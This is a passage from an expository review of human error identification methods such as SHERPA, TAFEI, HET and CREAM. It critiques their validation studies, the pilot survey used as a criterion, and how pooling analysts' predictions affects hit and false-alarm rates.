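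Baber's part in the field study raises a doubt about the comparison with predictions. He and Parker published the study in 1994, two years before the comparison appeared. If he made the predictions after the observations, he already knew many of the errors he was supposed to predict.

### What two analysts can show

Stanton and Baber criticise their own ticket machine study for using only two analysts, both of them experts. The two agreed very closely, with a correlation of about 0.9 for both methods, so people who know a method thoroughly can produce nearly the same list. With only one pair of analysts, the study can't show how often this happens or how much pairs differ, whereas the 36 students in the vending machine experiment formed 630 pairs. The two analysts had also developed TAFEI together, so they probably shared opinions that an outsider would not have about which errors were credible.

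It is also unclear what the correlation of 0.9 measures. If one analyst named ten of 15 error types and the other named nine of those ten, their correlation would be 0.87, so a figure of about 0.9 could mean that the lists differed by one error type. It could also come from a much larger grid on which both analysts left most cells blank.

The figures for novices add to the doubt. Baber and Stanton report correlations between analysts of 0.79 for TAFEI and 0.73 for SHERPA, which are exactly the average SI scores of the two student groups in their third session. These are probably mislabelled validity scores.

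The hit rates are also uncertain because they come from only 15 error types. If we treat these as a random sample of the errors people make with such machines, 12 hits are consistent with a true hit rate of about 52 to 96 percent, and 10 hits with a rate of about 38 to 88 percent. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the study which method is better, whichever account of it is right.

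*Error analysis of ticket vending machines* (1998), a separate study of London ticket machines, used a method called Dialogue Error Analysis to predict errors from a brief inspection of three machines. Observers then watched the machines in two phases, five years apart. The inspection had predicted much of the observed pattern of errors, and the study concludes that the method is enough to find and rank most problems with such simple interfaces.

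The comparison was not entirely independent, though, because the observers' error categories came from the inspection, and observers using those categories would tend to find the errors it predicted. Some errors fitted none of the categories, which suggests that the observers did not force every error into one, but also that the inspection had missed some errors.

### Five years of calibration records

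Written records can cover a much longer period than direct observation. Murgatroyd and Tait (1987) applied PHEA to an equipment calibration task and compared the predictions with errors recorded over five years. The method predicted 98 percent of the errors with serious consequences, a much higher percentage than the students predicted for the vending machine.

A hit rate of 98 percent requires at least about 40 recorded errors. These were probably not 40 different types, because the analysts identified only 60 errors in the whole task. The percentage may count events, in which case one common error that the analysts predicted correctly could account for many of the hits. An analyst could also reach 98 percent with a list in which most of the predicted errors never happened, because a hit rate does not include false alarms.

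A method's measured validity also depends on what its predictions are compared with. Maintenance records contain only the errors that someone noticed and wrote down, so if a technician sets a dial wrongly and corrects it straight away, the error is usually not recorded. Comparing predictions only with errors that had serious consequences reduces this problem, because those errors are harder to overlook. But it also excludes minor errors, which the method might have predicted less well.

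In the same study, two analysts examined the task independently, and about 70 percent of the 60 errors were on both lists. Eleven of the differences arose because one analyst knew the equipment better, and five because the analysts interpreted the procedures differently. By the same measure, two of the vending machine students shared only about 36 percent of the plausible errors that either had named. This fits the view that experience improves agreement, although the calibration figure again comes from a single pair. Making sure that both analysts know the equipment may also be a good way to reduce disagreement, since most of the differences on the calibration task had little to do with the error modes.

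### Accidents and hindsight

Because accidents include the errors that safety analysts most want to predict, Whalley and Kirwan (1989) tested HEI methods on four nuclear incidents and Kennedy (1995) on ten disasters. Kirwan (1992) assessed twelve methods against a set of criteria. Referring to these criteria, Stanton and Baber warned against relying on opinion and popularity, and added that Kirwan's sample was very small. They still described the few validation studies of HEI, including Kirwan's, as "quite optimistic".

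That optimism is less justified when the criterion is an accident, because an analyst who knows how the accident happened can't easily write the list of errors he or she would have written beforehand. For example, a pilot might dial the airspeed into the heading selector. Before any accident, this is one of ten error modes to consider for one small step of the landing. Once an aircraft has left its glideslope for this reason, the analyst will describe that step in detail and judge the error credible.

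Knowledge of the outcome can also affect the scoring. A prediction such as "wrong operation on right object" is short and vague, and an accident report may run to hundreds of pages, so someone looking for a match will often find one. Analysts can do this in good faith, and telling them to ignore the outcome is unlikely to help much.

The study counts only the errors that contributed to the accident, not false alarms, so even an analyst who has never heard of the accident can get an inflated score. An analyst who predicted every error mode at every step would account for nearly every accident and appear to have an almost perfect method, although the list would score no higher on SI than a blank one. To detect this, researchers would also have to score the predictions against operations in which nothing went wrong.

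Testing HEI on famous disasters involves another circularity. According to Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003), in *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, these methods were first developed in response to catastrophes such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl. If the lists of error modes were written with those accidents in mind, it is not surprising that they cover the errors behind them.

In a fairer test, researchers would give analysts descriptions of tasks from both accidents and uneventful operations without revealing the outcomes, and collect the predictions before anyone looked at the records. Other people, who didn't know which analyst or method had produced each prediction, would then judge whether it matched the records. The accidents would have to be obscure, since most safety analysts know how the famous ones ended.

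### Predictions tested in a simulator

A simulator avoids much of the problem of hindsight, because researchers can predict errors before watching operators deal with the same fault. Hollnagel, Kaarstad and Lee (1999) tested the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) this way in *Error mode prediction*. CREAM is meant to cover errors of thinking, such as a wrong diagnosis, as well as slips of the hand. Professional nuclear operators worked with different types of alarm system in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a complete control room. The predictions were correct in more than 70 percent of cases.

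The coverage of the predictions depended critically on how comprehensive the preceding task analysis was. The vending machine experiments couldn't show this effect because every trained student received a finished hierarchical task analysis (HTA).

Stanton and Baber cite the match for this study as 68.6 percent. Baber and Stanton attribute the same figure to an earlier book by Hollnagel and compare it with TAFEI's 67 percent as evidence that TAFEI performs well. But the two percentages may not measure the same thing. In a later test of CREAM, researchers predicted the most likely type of error at particular points in a scenario, if an error occurred there. This is a narrower task than predicting which errors people will make, and the score needs a different baseline. If 70 percent of all errors at those points were failures to notice an alarm, someone who predicted that failure every time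 would be right 70 percent of the time without using any method.

The later test took place at Halden in Norway, where an earlier study of CREAM had given promising results. *A Simulator Study of CREAM to Predict Cognitive Errors* (2003) describes predictions for two rather difficult fault scenarios, each run 15 times with different operators. The scorers had video, eye-movement recordings, the operators' spoken thoughts and an expert's commentary. They knew little beforehand about the experiment or the techniques, so they were less likely to see an error merely because someone had predicted it.

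The researchers predicted some error types successfully, but the results were generally less encouraging than before. They found problems with both CREAM and the data the analysis required, and thought the approach needed further development before it could be considered reliable and valid for research or safety assessment.

The earlier success may have depended partly on scorers knowing what to look for. But the scenarios were also difficult, and people who are new to a classification may apply it inconsistently. To separate these causes, researchers would need an informed and an uninformed team to score the same recordings.

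### Errors that nobody has seen yet

A false alarm may be an error that people can make but that nobody made while the researchers were watching. This is more likely when the researchers watched for only a short time, whether in a simulator or in the field.

Suppose customers make a certain error in a fraction p of purchases, and that purchases are independent of one another. The chance of not seeing the error in n purchases is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing nothing is

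p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For the 75 purchases at the vending machine it gives 3/75, so an error that none of those customers made could still occur in up to about 4 percent of purchases. For each Halden scenario the limit is about 20 percent, so an error that one crew in six would make might not have appeared in any of the 15 runs.

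| How often people make the error | Chance of missing it in 15 runs | In 75 purchases | In 300 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 20 | 46% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 1 time in 100 | 86% | 47% | 5% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 99% | 93% | 74% |

The ticket machine record suggests that rare errors do not explain most of the 15.4 false alarms that the average student raised using SHERPA. No new type of error appeared after the first 75 purchases, although the record covered at least 225 more. By the rule of three, all the unobserved types together should occur in no more than about 1.3 percent of purchases (3/225). This limit is slightly too low because the researchers chose the 75-purchase cutoff after seeing the data.

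If the vending machine resembled the ticket machine in this respect, 15 unseen errors could each occur, on average, in fewer than one purchase in a thousand. Most of SHERPA's false alarms would then be errors that customers make very rarely or never, and the designer of a chocolate machine could reasonably ignore them.

In a dangerous task, rare errors might matter more than all the others. Suppose one error occurs in 10 percent of operations and costs £10 each time, and another occurs in 0.1 percent and costs £10,000. The rare error costs £10 per operation on average and the common one £1, but an observer who watches 75 operations has a 93 percent chance of not seeing the rare one. An analyst who predicts both errors will probably get one hit and one false alarm, and so score worse than an analyst who predicts only the common one.

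Harmful errors may tend to be rare, since operators take more care and designers add guards and interlocks where a mistake would be disastrous. If so, a short period of observation mostly tests how well analysts predict the least harmful errors.

Unseen errors don't always count against the analyst, however. If people occasionally make an error that the analyst didn't predict and the observer didn't see, it counts as a correct rejection when it should be a miss. A more complete record would turn some false alarms into hits and some correct rejections into misses, and the incomplete record doesn't show whether a method's score would rise or fall as a result.

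The calculation also assumes that the customers in the sample resemble those who use the machine at other times. Observing 75 students buying chocolate on a weekday afternoon gives little information about visitors who have never seen the machine or can't read the instructions. Their error rate may exceed even the 4 percent limit.

Longer observation helps, but it soon takes too much time to be practical. To be reasonably sure of seeing an error that occurs once in a thousand ticket purchases, an observer would need to watch about 3,000 purchases, which would take around 480 hours at the rate of the Underground study. For a similarly rare error on a flight deck, an observer would need to watch thousands of landings, which is one reason to ask pilots about the errors they remember instead.

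## Predictions compared with errors that pilots reported

Accident records are of little use for checking predictions about pilot error in a cockpit. Airliners in the 1990s had roughly one serious accident per million departures, and Harris and colleagues found that accident reports lack enough detail to show which slips the cockpit's design had caused. Incident reports are far more common but contain even less about how pilots handled the controls. A pilot who turns the wrong knob, notices and turns it back will probably never report it. Harris and colleagues therefore asked pilots which errors they had made.

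### What the pilots reported

To write the questionnaire, the researchers began with the task analysis of the automatic landing in Aircraft X and listed every error a pilot could make with the autopilot panel, plus a few for the flaps and speed brake. They then added errors from observation flights and from interviews with pilots qualified on the aircraft. After a trial with some senior pilots, the questionnaire had 70 questions, including 11 on airspeed, 10 on flaps and 1 on the landing gear. For each error, pilots answered yes or no to whether they had made it themselves and whether they knew of another pilot who had. They could also write in errors that the questions didn't cover.

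Pilots at three British airlines received the questionnaire, and 46 replied in time. They had an average of 6,832 flying hours, including 1,185 on Aircraft X. Harris and colleagues do not report how many pilots they contacted, so the response rate is unknown. Pilots who had an error to report may have been more likely to reply.

Together the 46 pilots reported 57 types of error. Here are some of them.

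| Error | Had made it | Knew of another pilot who had |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted the heading knob instead of the speed knob | 78.3% | 65.2% |
| Had the wrong barometric pressure set | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Turned the speed knob the wrong way at first | 39.1% | 37.0% |
| Did not monitor the glideslope, and found that the aircraft had not intercepted it | 39.1% | 52.2% |
| Left the landing gear up until reminded | 19.6% | 37.0% |
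| Confused flight path angle mode with vertical speed mode | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| Moved the flap lever instead of the speed brake lever | 0% | 6.5% |

These percentages show how many pilots had ever made an error, not how often they made it. A pilot who mixed up the two knobs once in ten years counts the same as one who does it every month.

Some of the errors look trivial but can lead to accidents. *Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2009) compared four methods of predicting errors on the same landing task. As background, it describes the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, whose crew set an excessive descent rate when they meant to set a flight path angle, because one control served both functions. Four of the 46 pilots in the survey had confused the same two modes. Aircraft X is probably also an A320, since a worked example in the 2009 paper gives that type for the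 landing at New Orleans.

### Eight engineers with SHERPA

Harris and colleagues recruited eight graduate engineers, aged 22 to 55, none of whom was an expert in human factors or aviation. The engineers saw SHERPA demonstrated on an in-car task and practised it on another everyday task. For the landing, they had a completed HTA, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on a flight simulator program. They made their predictions twice, four weeks apart.

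| Engineer | Hits, session 1 | False alarms | SI | Hits, session 2 | False alarms | SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 66 | 0.72 | 51 | 43 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 54 | 38 | 0.69 | 62 | 45 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 52 | 38 | 0.68 | 44 | 27 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 62 | 76 | 0.66 | 98 | 116 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 48 | 44 | 0.58 | 60 | 76 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 68 | 42 | 0.75 | 74 | 51 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 83 | 86 | 0.74 | 80 | 83 | 0.73 |
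| 8 | 38 | 29 | 0.63 | 71 | 42 | 0.76 |
| Mean | 59.5 | 52.4 | 0.68 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 0.71 |

Hits and misses add up to about 104 for each engineer, although the pilots reported only 57 types of error. Harris and colleagues don't explain the difference, but most likely they counted an error again at every step where it could occur. The pilot dials in a lower speed three times during the approach, so a single reported error, such as using the wrong knob, could count as three errors to predict. An engineer who wrote it down once, assuming that covered all three steps, would then lose two hits. Some of the variation between the engineers may therefore come from how thoroughly they filled in the form.

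In the first session, one engineer found 38 of the 104 errors and another found 83, although both had the same training and materials. The engineers' lists ranged from 67 to 169 predictions. The share of false alarms varied much less. It was 47 percent overall in both sessions and between 37 and 56 percent for every engineer, whether the list was short or long. The engineers seem to have differed mainly in how many errors they were willing to write down, and less in how well they could tell real errors from false alarms.

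SI barely reflects this difference. Engineers 4, 6 and 8 all scored 0.76 in the second session, but engineer 4 found 98 of the 104 errors and raised 116 false alarms, while engineer 8 found 71 errors and raised 42 false alarms. A certification office working from engineer 4's list would have many more false alarms to rule out but would miss far fewer errors.

The rise in mean SI from 0.68 to 0.71 also reflects longer lists of predicted errors more than greater skill. Average hits and average false alarms each rose by eight. With 104 errors and 269 non-errors, each hit adds 1/208 to SI and each false alarm subtracts 1/538, so eight more of each raise it by about 0.02. This accounts for the whole improvement once an apparent misprint in engineer 5's first row is corrected.

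Harris and colleagues expect analysts to improve with practice. They cite the earlier SHERPA experiment with students as evidence that false alarms fall over time while hits hardly change, but acknowledge that their own engineers followed a different pattern. The earlier evidence is also puzzling, because the students' average SI fell from 0.76 to 0.73 over three sessions, when fewer false alarms with the same hits should have raised it.

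### Whether the same engineer does as well again

Harris and colleagues report a test-retest correlation of about 0.7, which they call moderate, but do not specify which scores they correlated. Readers can repeat the calculation for each measure using the table above.

| Measure | Correlation between sessions |
|---|---|
| SI | 0.29 |
| Hits | 0.26 |
| False alarms | 0.69 |
| All predictions, right or wrong | 0.54 |

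Only the correlation for false alarms is near 0.7. The published figure may be that correlation, or Harris and colleagues may have compared the two sessions in another way, such as step by step. If accuracy means SI, the published figure doesn't measure how repeatable the engineers' accuracy was.

The figure for SI is even less reliable because of engineer 5. The paper reports 116 misses and 285 correct rejections for this engineer in the first session, which makes 164 errors and 329 non-errors. Everyone else had 103 or 104 errors and 269 non-errors. If the true counts were 56 misses and 225 correct rejections, the totals would match everyone else's and the SI would be 0.65. The published SI of 0.58 matches the published counts, so the mistake probably occurred before the SI was calculated rather than in printing. With an SI of 0.65 for engineer 5, the correlation for SI drops from 0.29 to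 0.08.

One changed row can do this because there are only eight. With eight people, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8 for a correlation of 0.29, and from about 0 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.69. So these data are compatible with both good repeatability and none, and they can't establish that false alarms are more repeatable than hits.

The scores changed little between sessions, despite the low correlation. With engineer 5 corrected, the average engineer's SI changed by only 0.04. The eight engineers started with similar scores, all between 0.63 and 0.75, so even small changes could alter their order.

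With those reservations, the results suggest that the number of errors an analyst predicts may be more consistent over time than the accuracy of the predictions. Engineer 7, for example, made 169 predictions the first time and 163 the second. This would fit the signal detection view, in which each analyst has a personal threshold for calling an error credible. But engineer 4 went from 138 predictions to 214, and engineer 8 from 67 to 113. Someone who hires an analyst based on one earlier review might be able to estimate roughly how many errors the analyst will predict next time, but would learn little about how accurate those predictions will be.

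### HET against three other methods

HET was new when this group tested it. Stanton, Harris and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)*, concluded that it outperformed SHERPA and two other methods on an approach and landing. The 2009 paper cites this result as independent support, but it compares the same four methods on the same task and may well share data with the 2006 paper, so it is safer not to count the result twice.

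For the 2009 comparison, 37 undergraduates aged 19 to 21 each learned one method.

| Method | Students | What the analyst considers at each step |
|---|---|---|
| HET | 8 | The same twelve error modes every time |
| SHERPA | 9 | The error modes for that class of step |
| Human error HAZOP | 9 | Guidewords such as "not done", "more than" and "later than" |
| HEIST | 11 | Questions, such as whether the operator could fail to act in time |

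Engineers at the chemical company ICI developed HAZOP (hazard and operability study) in the late 1960s to review plant designs. The human error version uses guidewords suited to people's actions. Engineers normally carry out a HAZOP as a group, but here each student worked alone, so the test may underestimate the method. HEIST, the Human Error Identification in Systems Tool, links its questions to likely causes and remedies, which makes it slower to use.

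The students practised on the vending machine, compared their predictions with an expert's, and then analysed the landing on their own, and again four weeks later. The practice feedback may have influenced how many errors they predicted, because it was based on the expert's predictions rather than a record of what customers did. A student who tries to match an expert's list learns to predict errors as readily as the expert does, including errors that people do not make.

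Stanton and colleagues scored the lists against the same survey of 46 pilots. HET had the highest SI of the four methods, 0.66 in the first session and 0.65 in the second. It also had the highest hit rate, at 0.88 and then 0.89. Putting the first session's figures into the SI formula gives the false alarm rate:

0.66 = (0.88 + 1 − FA rate) / 2, so FA rate = 0.56

The same sum for the second session gives 0.59. The average HET student therefore caught almost nine in ten of the errors that pilots reported, and also predicted more than half of the errors that no pilot reported. If the engineers' grid of 104 errors and 269 non-errors had applied, that would mean about 92 hits and 151 false alarms, compared with 60 and 52 for the average engineer in the first session. (HET has its own list of modes and so its own grid, which makes this only a rough comparison.)

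Human error HAZOP had the lowest false alarm rate in the first session, 0.35, and since its SI was below HET's, its hit rate can't have been much above two thirds. In the second session, the HEIST students found significantly more errors than a list pooled from all four methods, but their SI was lower than HET's, so they too must have raised many false alarms. The SHERPA students had fewer hits and more false alarms than the pooled list in that session.

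Stanton and colleagues think HET did best because they based its error modes partly on a review of aviation incidents, whereas the other three methods came from nuclear power and process control. This is reasonable, but HET also prompts the analyst more often. For a step classed as a selection, an analyst considers two error modes with SHERPA and twelve with HET. More prompts would probably produce more hits and more false alarms, whatever industry the modes came from.

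HET's lead over SHERPA is also less certain than the ranking suggests. The 2009 paper tests each method for a significant difference from the pooled list, but doesn't test HET against SHERPA directly. On SI, HET did not differ significantly from the pooled list and SHERPA was significantly worse, but this doesn't prove that HET and SHERPA differ. The engineers who used SHERPA also scored 0.68 and 0.71 against the same survey, slightly above the students who used HET. This may be because the grids were different or because the engineers were better at the task. The methods' scores differ by a few hundredths, which is no more than the difference between two groups of people who used the same method.

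Stanton and colleagues call their sample of students a "worst case" and admit that it is a significant limitation. They chose people without experience because certification staff who are not human factors specialists would have to use the method. They argue that if such people perform acceptably, experienced analysts should too. They also suggest that knowledge of the domain may matter less than people assume. This seems premature, since they did not have pilots or experienced analysts do the same task for comparison.

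### How far the survey works as a criterion

All these scores depend on the questionnaire. Harris and colleagues wrote many of its questions by going through the HTA and listing what could go wrong, and they then asked the engineers to do the same. The questionnaire and the predictions were therefore both likely to include errors that fit into a single step of the HTA, and to miss errors that involve no particular step, such as a crew misunderstanding each other about who is watching the speed. The interviews and the space for comments helped, but a pilot who has just answered 70 specific questions will mostly remember errors of the same kind.

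This probably inflates the hit rate. The questionnaire also inflates the false alarms, because its 70 questions can hardly have covered all 373 possible errors in the engineers' grid, even if some questions covered several steps. A predicted error that no question mentioned counted as a hit only if a pilot wrote it in. Some of the 52 false alarms on the average list may therefore be errors that pilots make but weren't asked about. Pilots also can't report slips that they never noticed.

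Harris and colleagues set a very low threshold, counting an error as real if a single pilot had made it or knew of someone who had, at any time on that type of aircraft. Their table of errors that more than two pilots reported in reply to a question has 20 entries. The other 37 of the 57 types, almost two thirds of the criterion, rest on the memories of one or two pilots each or on written comments, and some of this evidence is hearsay.

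A stricter rule, such as counting only errors that at least three pilots reported, would change the scores, though it's hard to say in which direction. Many of the engineers' hits would become false alarms, and many of their misses would become correct rejections. SI would rise if the engineers predicted common errors better than rare ones, which seems likely, but Harris and colleagues do not publish the predictions error by error.

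With its low threshold, the survey could pick up errors that an observer on the flight deck would not see for years, because the 46 pilots had about 54,000 hours on Aircraft X between them and each could also report colleagues' errors. It still can't rule an error out. By the rule of three, up to 6 or 7 percent of all pilots on the type could have made an error that none of the 46 had made.

*Using HET taxonomy to help stop human error* (2010) describes a later project that used HET's own error modes to collect error data from pilots. That approach makes sense for studying errors in flight, but the data would be a poor standard for testing HET's predictions. Pilots would have answered the same twelve prompts that the analysts used, so an error outside those twelve would be unlikely to appear in either the pilots' reports or the analysts' predictions.

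### The case for accepting false alarms

Harris and colleagues accept more false alarms in order to get more hits, because hits are what matter in a safety-critical industry. A missed error may go into service on every aircraft of the type, whereas a false alarm takes someone time to investigate. Harris and colleagues add that no authority would certify a flight deck on one analyst's assessment alone, and that the combined list from all eight engineers did much better than the average engineer's list. Stanton and colleagues similarly argue for pooling the predictions of several analysts who use different methods.

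The engineers' second session gives this argument some support. Engineer 4 added 76 predictions in that session, and 36 of them were hits. Random additions would have produced about 14 hits, because only 42 of the 235 errors that this engineer hadn't predicted in the first session, or 18 percent, were real. The final list missed only six errors. If a certification team can examine 214 predictions, it should prefer this list to engineer 8's shorter one, which missed 33.

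But false alarms don't guarantee hits. The average engineer in the first session raised 52 false alarms and still missed more than 40 of the 104 errors. The argument for tolerating false alarms also sets no limit on how many errors to predict. Predicting every possible error would give a false alarm rate of 1, and HET's rate is already 0.56. Neither paper estimates how much work it takes to examine a prediction.

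A team with a long list would presumably start with the errors that the analyst rated as most likely and most serious. This works only if the ratings are accurate, and the validation studies did not test them. Only one rating can be checked against the survey, and it looks too low. In the SHERPA extract described earlier, dialling the speed into the heading knob has a medium probability, meaning that it has happened once or twice, but 36 of the 46 pilots surveyed had done it themselves.

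## What several analysts find together

Harris and colleagues relied on a certification team to make up for the modest scores of single analysts. A little probability shows how far a team can help. An analyst who finds an error with probability p misses it with probability 1 − p. If n analysts work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is

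1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.5, two analysts find 75 percent of the errors, three find 88 percent and five find 97 percent.

False alarms accumulate in the same way if the team takes the union of the individual lists, keeping every error that anyone predicted. In their first session, the engineers who used SHERPA on the landing predicted an average of 57 percent of the real errors and 19 percent of the non-errors. If engineers with these rates worked independently, the unions of their lists would look like this.

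| Engineers | Share of real errors on the joint list | Share of non-errors on it | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 19% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 82% | 35% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 97% | 58% | 0.69 |
| 8 | almost 100% | 82% | 0.59 |

The index is highest with two engineers and much lower with eight than with one. Four engineers find nearly all the real errors, so the other four add mostly false alarms.

### Errors that every analyst finds hard

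The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. In the first session of the vending machine experiment, most of the 36 TAFEI students predicted the forgotten change, but only one predicted the flap error. The average student found 4.4 of the nine real errors, or 48 percent. From that average, the formula gives 8.7 errors for five students and 9.0 for ten. But five students picked at random from this class would find only 7.7 on average, and ten would find 8.2. Most of the shortfall comes from the flap error, which a group of ten would miss 72 percent of the time.

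The gap widens when more of the errors are hard. Suppose a task has 20 easy errors, which each analyst finds with probability 0.9, and 20 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, so the formula gives 97 percent of errors found by five analysts together, but they would find only about 70 percent. If nobody on the team would ever think of an error, p is 0 for that error, and adding similar analysts does not help find it.

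### The evaluator curve

Usability specialists use the same arithmetic to decide how many people should check a product. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, examined 11 studies and found that a Poisson process described the results well. In this model, each additional user or evaluator finds, on average, the same fraction of the remaining problems. If that fraction is 30 percent, five evaluators find 83 percent of the problems, close to the 80 percent that Stanton and Baber disputed. For a medium-sized project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that four evaluations would give the highest ratio of benefit to cost, though up to 16 would be worth paying for.

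The fraction of problems that a single evaluator finds varied widely from study to study, and it strongly affects how many a group finds. If five evaluators each find 10 percent of the problems, together they find 41 percent, but if each finds half, together they find 97 percent. Nielsen and Landauer proposed estimating the fraction from the first few tests, but those tests mostly reveal problems that are easy to find.

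Later work showed how much problems differ in how easy they are to detect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse videotapes of the same four test sessions. Of the 93 problems detected, 20 percent were detected by all four evaluators and 46 percent by only one. If every problem had been equally easy to detect, these figures would have been about 6 percent and 28 percent, assuming that half of the remaining problems had two finders and half had three. The sessions therefore contained more obvious problems, and more that most evaluators overlooked, than equal difficulty would predict. According to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, Hertzum and Jacobsen later compared several evaluation methods and found that agreement between evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 percent.

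A curve of this kind levels off when the team stops finding new problems, which can happen long before it has found them all. The total is often just the number of problems that somebody found. Screening papers for a literature review has the same problem. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), all nine sets of screening decisions, some by people and some by language models, kept the same 84 of the 316 eligible records, and seven records were kept in only one set. But a record could count as eligible only if at least one of the study's four original workflows had put it forward, so nobody knows how many eligible records all four missed.

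### The two pooled results from aviation

Harris and colleagues report a much better result than the arithmetic suggests. Together, their eight engineers predicted 52 of the 57 types of error that pilots reported and raised only four false alarms. This gives an SI of 0.945, which Harris and colleagues round to about 0.9 and call "exceptionally high". They write that "one or more of the analysts" predicted each of the 52 errors, which describes a union of the analysts' predictions.

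However, a union is at least as long as the longest list in it, and every engineer listed more than 56 errors. In the first session, engineer 7 alone raised 86 false alarms. With 269 non-errors on the grid, those would limit the union's SI to 0.84 even if the team had found every real error. In the second session, engineer 4 raised 116, which lowers the limit to 0.78.

The pooled table is also smaller than the individual ones, perhaps because it counts each type of error once instead of at every step. But that can't easily explain the four false alarms. If Harris and colleagues merged the 373 cells of the individual tables into the pooled table's 240, each of the 184 merged cells that nobody predicted must contain at least one original cell. That leaves at most 189 original cells for the 56 that someone predicted. Engineer 4's second list has 214 predictions, which is too many. Engineer 7's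 first list has 169, so the other seven engineers could have added only 20 more between them.

Harris and colleagues do not say which session they pooled. Whichever it was, they seem to have left out many of the engineers' predictions or counted them by a rule that the paper doesn't give. The pooled score of 0.9 therefore can't be compared with the 0.68 for single engineers, and it is poor evidence that pooling raised the score.

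The comparison of four methods has a similar gap. Stanton and colleagues pooled the predictions of six students from each method group and obtained an SI of 0.69 in both sessions. That was slightly, but not significantly, above the 0.66 and 0.65 of the average HET student. In the second session the pool had a false alarm rate of 0.34, the lowest of all. Its hit rate follows from the SI formula:

0.69 = (hit rate + 1 − 0.34) / 2, so hit rate = 0.72

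The HET students had an average hit rate of 0.89 in that session. The pool had a lower hit rate than that, and a lower false alarm rate than any of the four groups. It can't be a union of lists over the same cells, because a union includes all its members' hits and false alarms, so both its rates must be at least as high as each member's. It can't be a plain average of the four groups either, because an average can't be lower than every group in it.

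Stanton and colleagues write that they "pooled together" the predictions without explaining how, but their significance tests allow a guess. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of scores by rank, and several of the results have a p of 0.0039. The test gives that value when six scores all exceed six others. Comparing a single joint list with six students could not have produced a p below about 0.13. So the pool probably consisted of six scores, perhaps from six teams with one student per method.

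If those teams kept an error only when several members had predicted it, they would lose both hits and false alarms, as the pool did. Alternatively, combining four sets of error modes may have produced a larger grid, and so more correct rejections. Stanton and colleagues had warned that pooling could increase false alarms. When it didn't, they attributed the pool's better accuracy to its more comprehensive set of error modes, which could explain extra hits but hardly fewer false alarms.

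The experiment also changed both the number of analysts and the mix of methods, because Stanton and colleagues compared a mixed pool with the average HET student and never pooled the HET students' lists with one another. The result therefore does not show whether a manager with four analysts should train all of them in HET or each in a different method.

### Union, vote or discussion

A team can choose to keep only the predictions that two, three or more members made. The expected results below are for eight independent engineers with the average rates from the first session, on the grid of 104 errors and 269 non-errors.

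| Engineers who must predict an error | Hits | False alarms | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 (union) | 104 | 221 | 0.59 |
| At least 2 | 103 | 129 | 0.75 |
| At least 3 | 97 | 52 | 0.87 |
| At least 4 | 81 | 14 | 0.86 |
| At least 5 (majority) | 55 | 2 | 0.76 |

If a team pools its predictions and keeps only those made by at least three engineers, it gets 97 hits instead of the average engineer's 60, with the same number of false alarms. Lowering the requirement to two engineers would add about six hits and nearly 80 false alarms. A majority vote is too strict here and finds fewer errors than one engineer working alone.

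These figures probably overstate how well voting works, because they again treat all errors as equally easy to predict. The vending machine data include real differences in difficulty, so they can be used to check this. The table below shows the average for all possible teams of five TAFEI students in the first session.

| Joint list | Hits out of nine | False alarms | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
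| Union of five | 7.7 | at most about 5.5 | about 0.89 |
| Majority of five | 4.5 | about 0.5 | 0.75 |

Here the union of the students' predictions does far better than a majority vote. The TAFEI students raised so few false alarms that a team could include all of them without much harm. A majority vote keeps mainly the errors that most students would have predicted, so it hardly improves on one student, and it would discard the flap error every time.

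The better rule therefore depends on how many false alarms the analysts raise and whether only a few people know about the errors that matter. In the calibration study, requiring both analysts to agree would have removed any error that only the analyst who knew the equipment better had thought of.

Discussion might avoid this, because the person who knows the equipment can explain why one error is possible and a colleague can explain why another isn't. But it might fail if the others defer to the most senior analyst. The comparison of four methods can't show whether either happens, because the students worked separately on the landing. A sensible compromise would be for analysts to write their lists alone, then discuss them and keep any prediction made by only one analyst unless someone can give a reason against it.

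### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Combining analysts' lists cannot recover an error that is on none of them, but the overlap between lists gives some idea of how many such errors remain. Biologists use the same principle to estimate animal populations, a method called capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later see how many in a second catch have marks. If few do, the population is probably large.

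The mathematician George Pólya suggested the equivalent for proofreaders in 1975, as Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Suppose a text has e errors, and two readers find each one independently with probabilities p and q. The first reader finds about a = pe errors, the second about b = qe, and both find about c = pqe of the same ones. The unknown probabilities cancel out:

e ≈ ab / c

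For example, one reviewer finds 12 bad steps in a plan, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12, so those 10 steps are presumably about half of all the bad steps, and the plan should have about 20 (12 × 10 / 6). Together the reviewers found 16 different steps, so they both missed about 4.

If the plan also has ten bad steps that neither reviewer would ever recognise, the two lists and the estimate of 20 stay the same, but the reviewers have missed 14 steps instead of four.

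The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely hard to find. In the earlier task with 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, each of two analysts would find 20 errors on average, 18 easy and two hard, and they would have about 16.4 in common. The formula would then give a total of 24.4 errors. Since the analysts would have found 23.6 between them, they would conclude that less than one remained, when more than 16 did.

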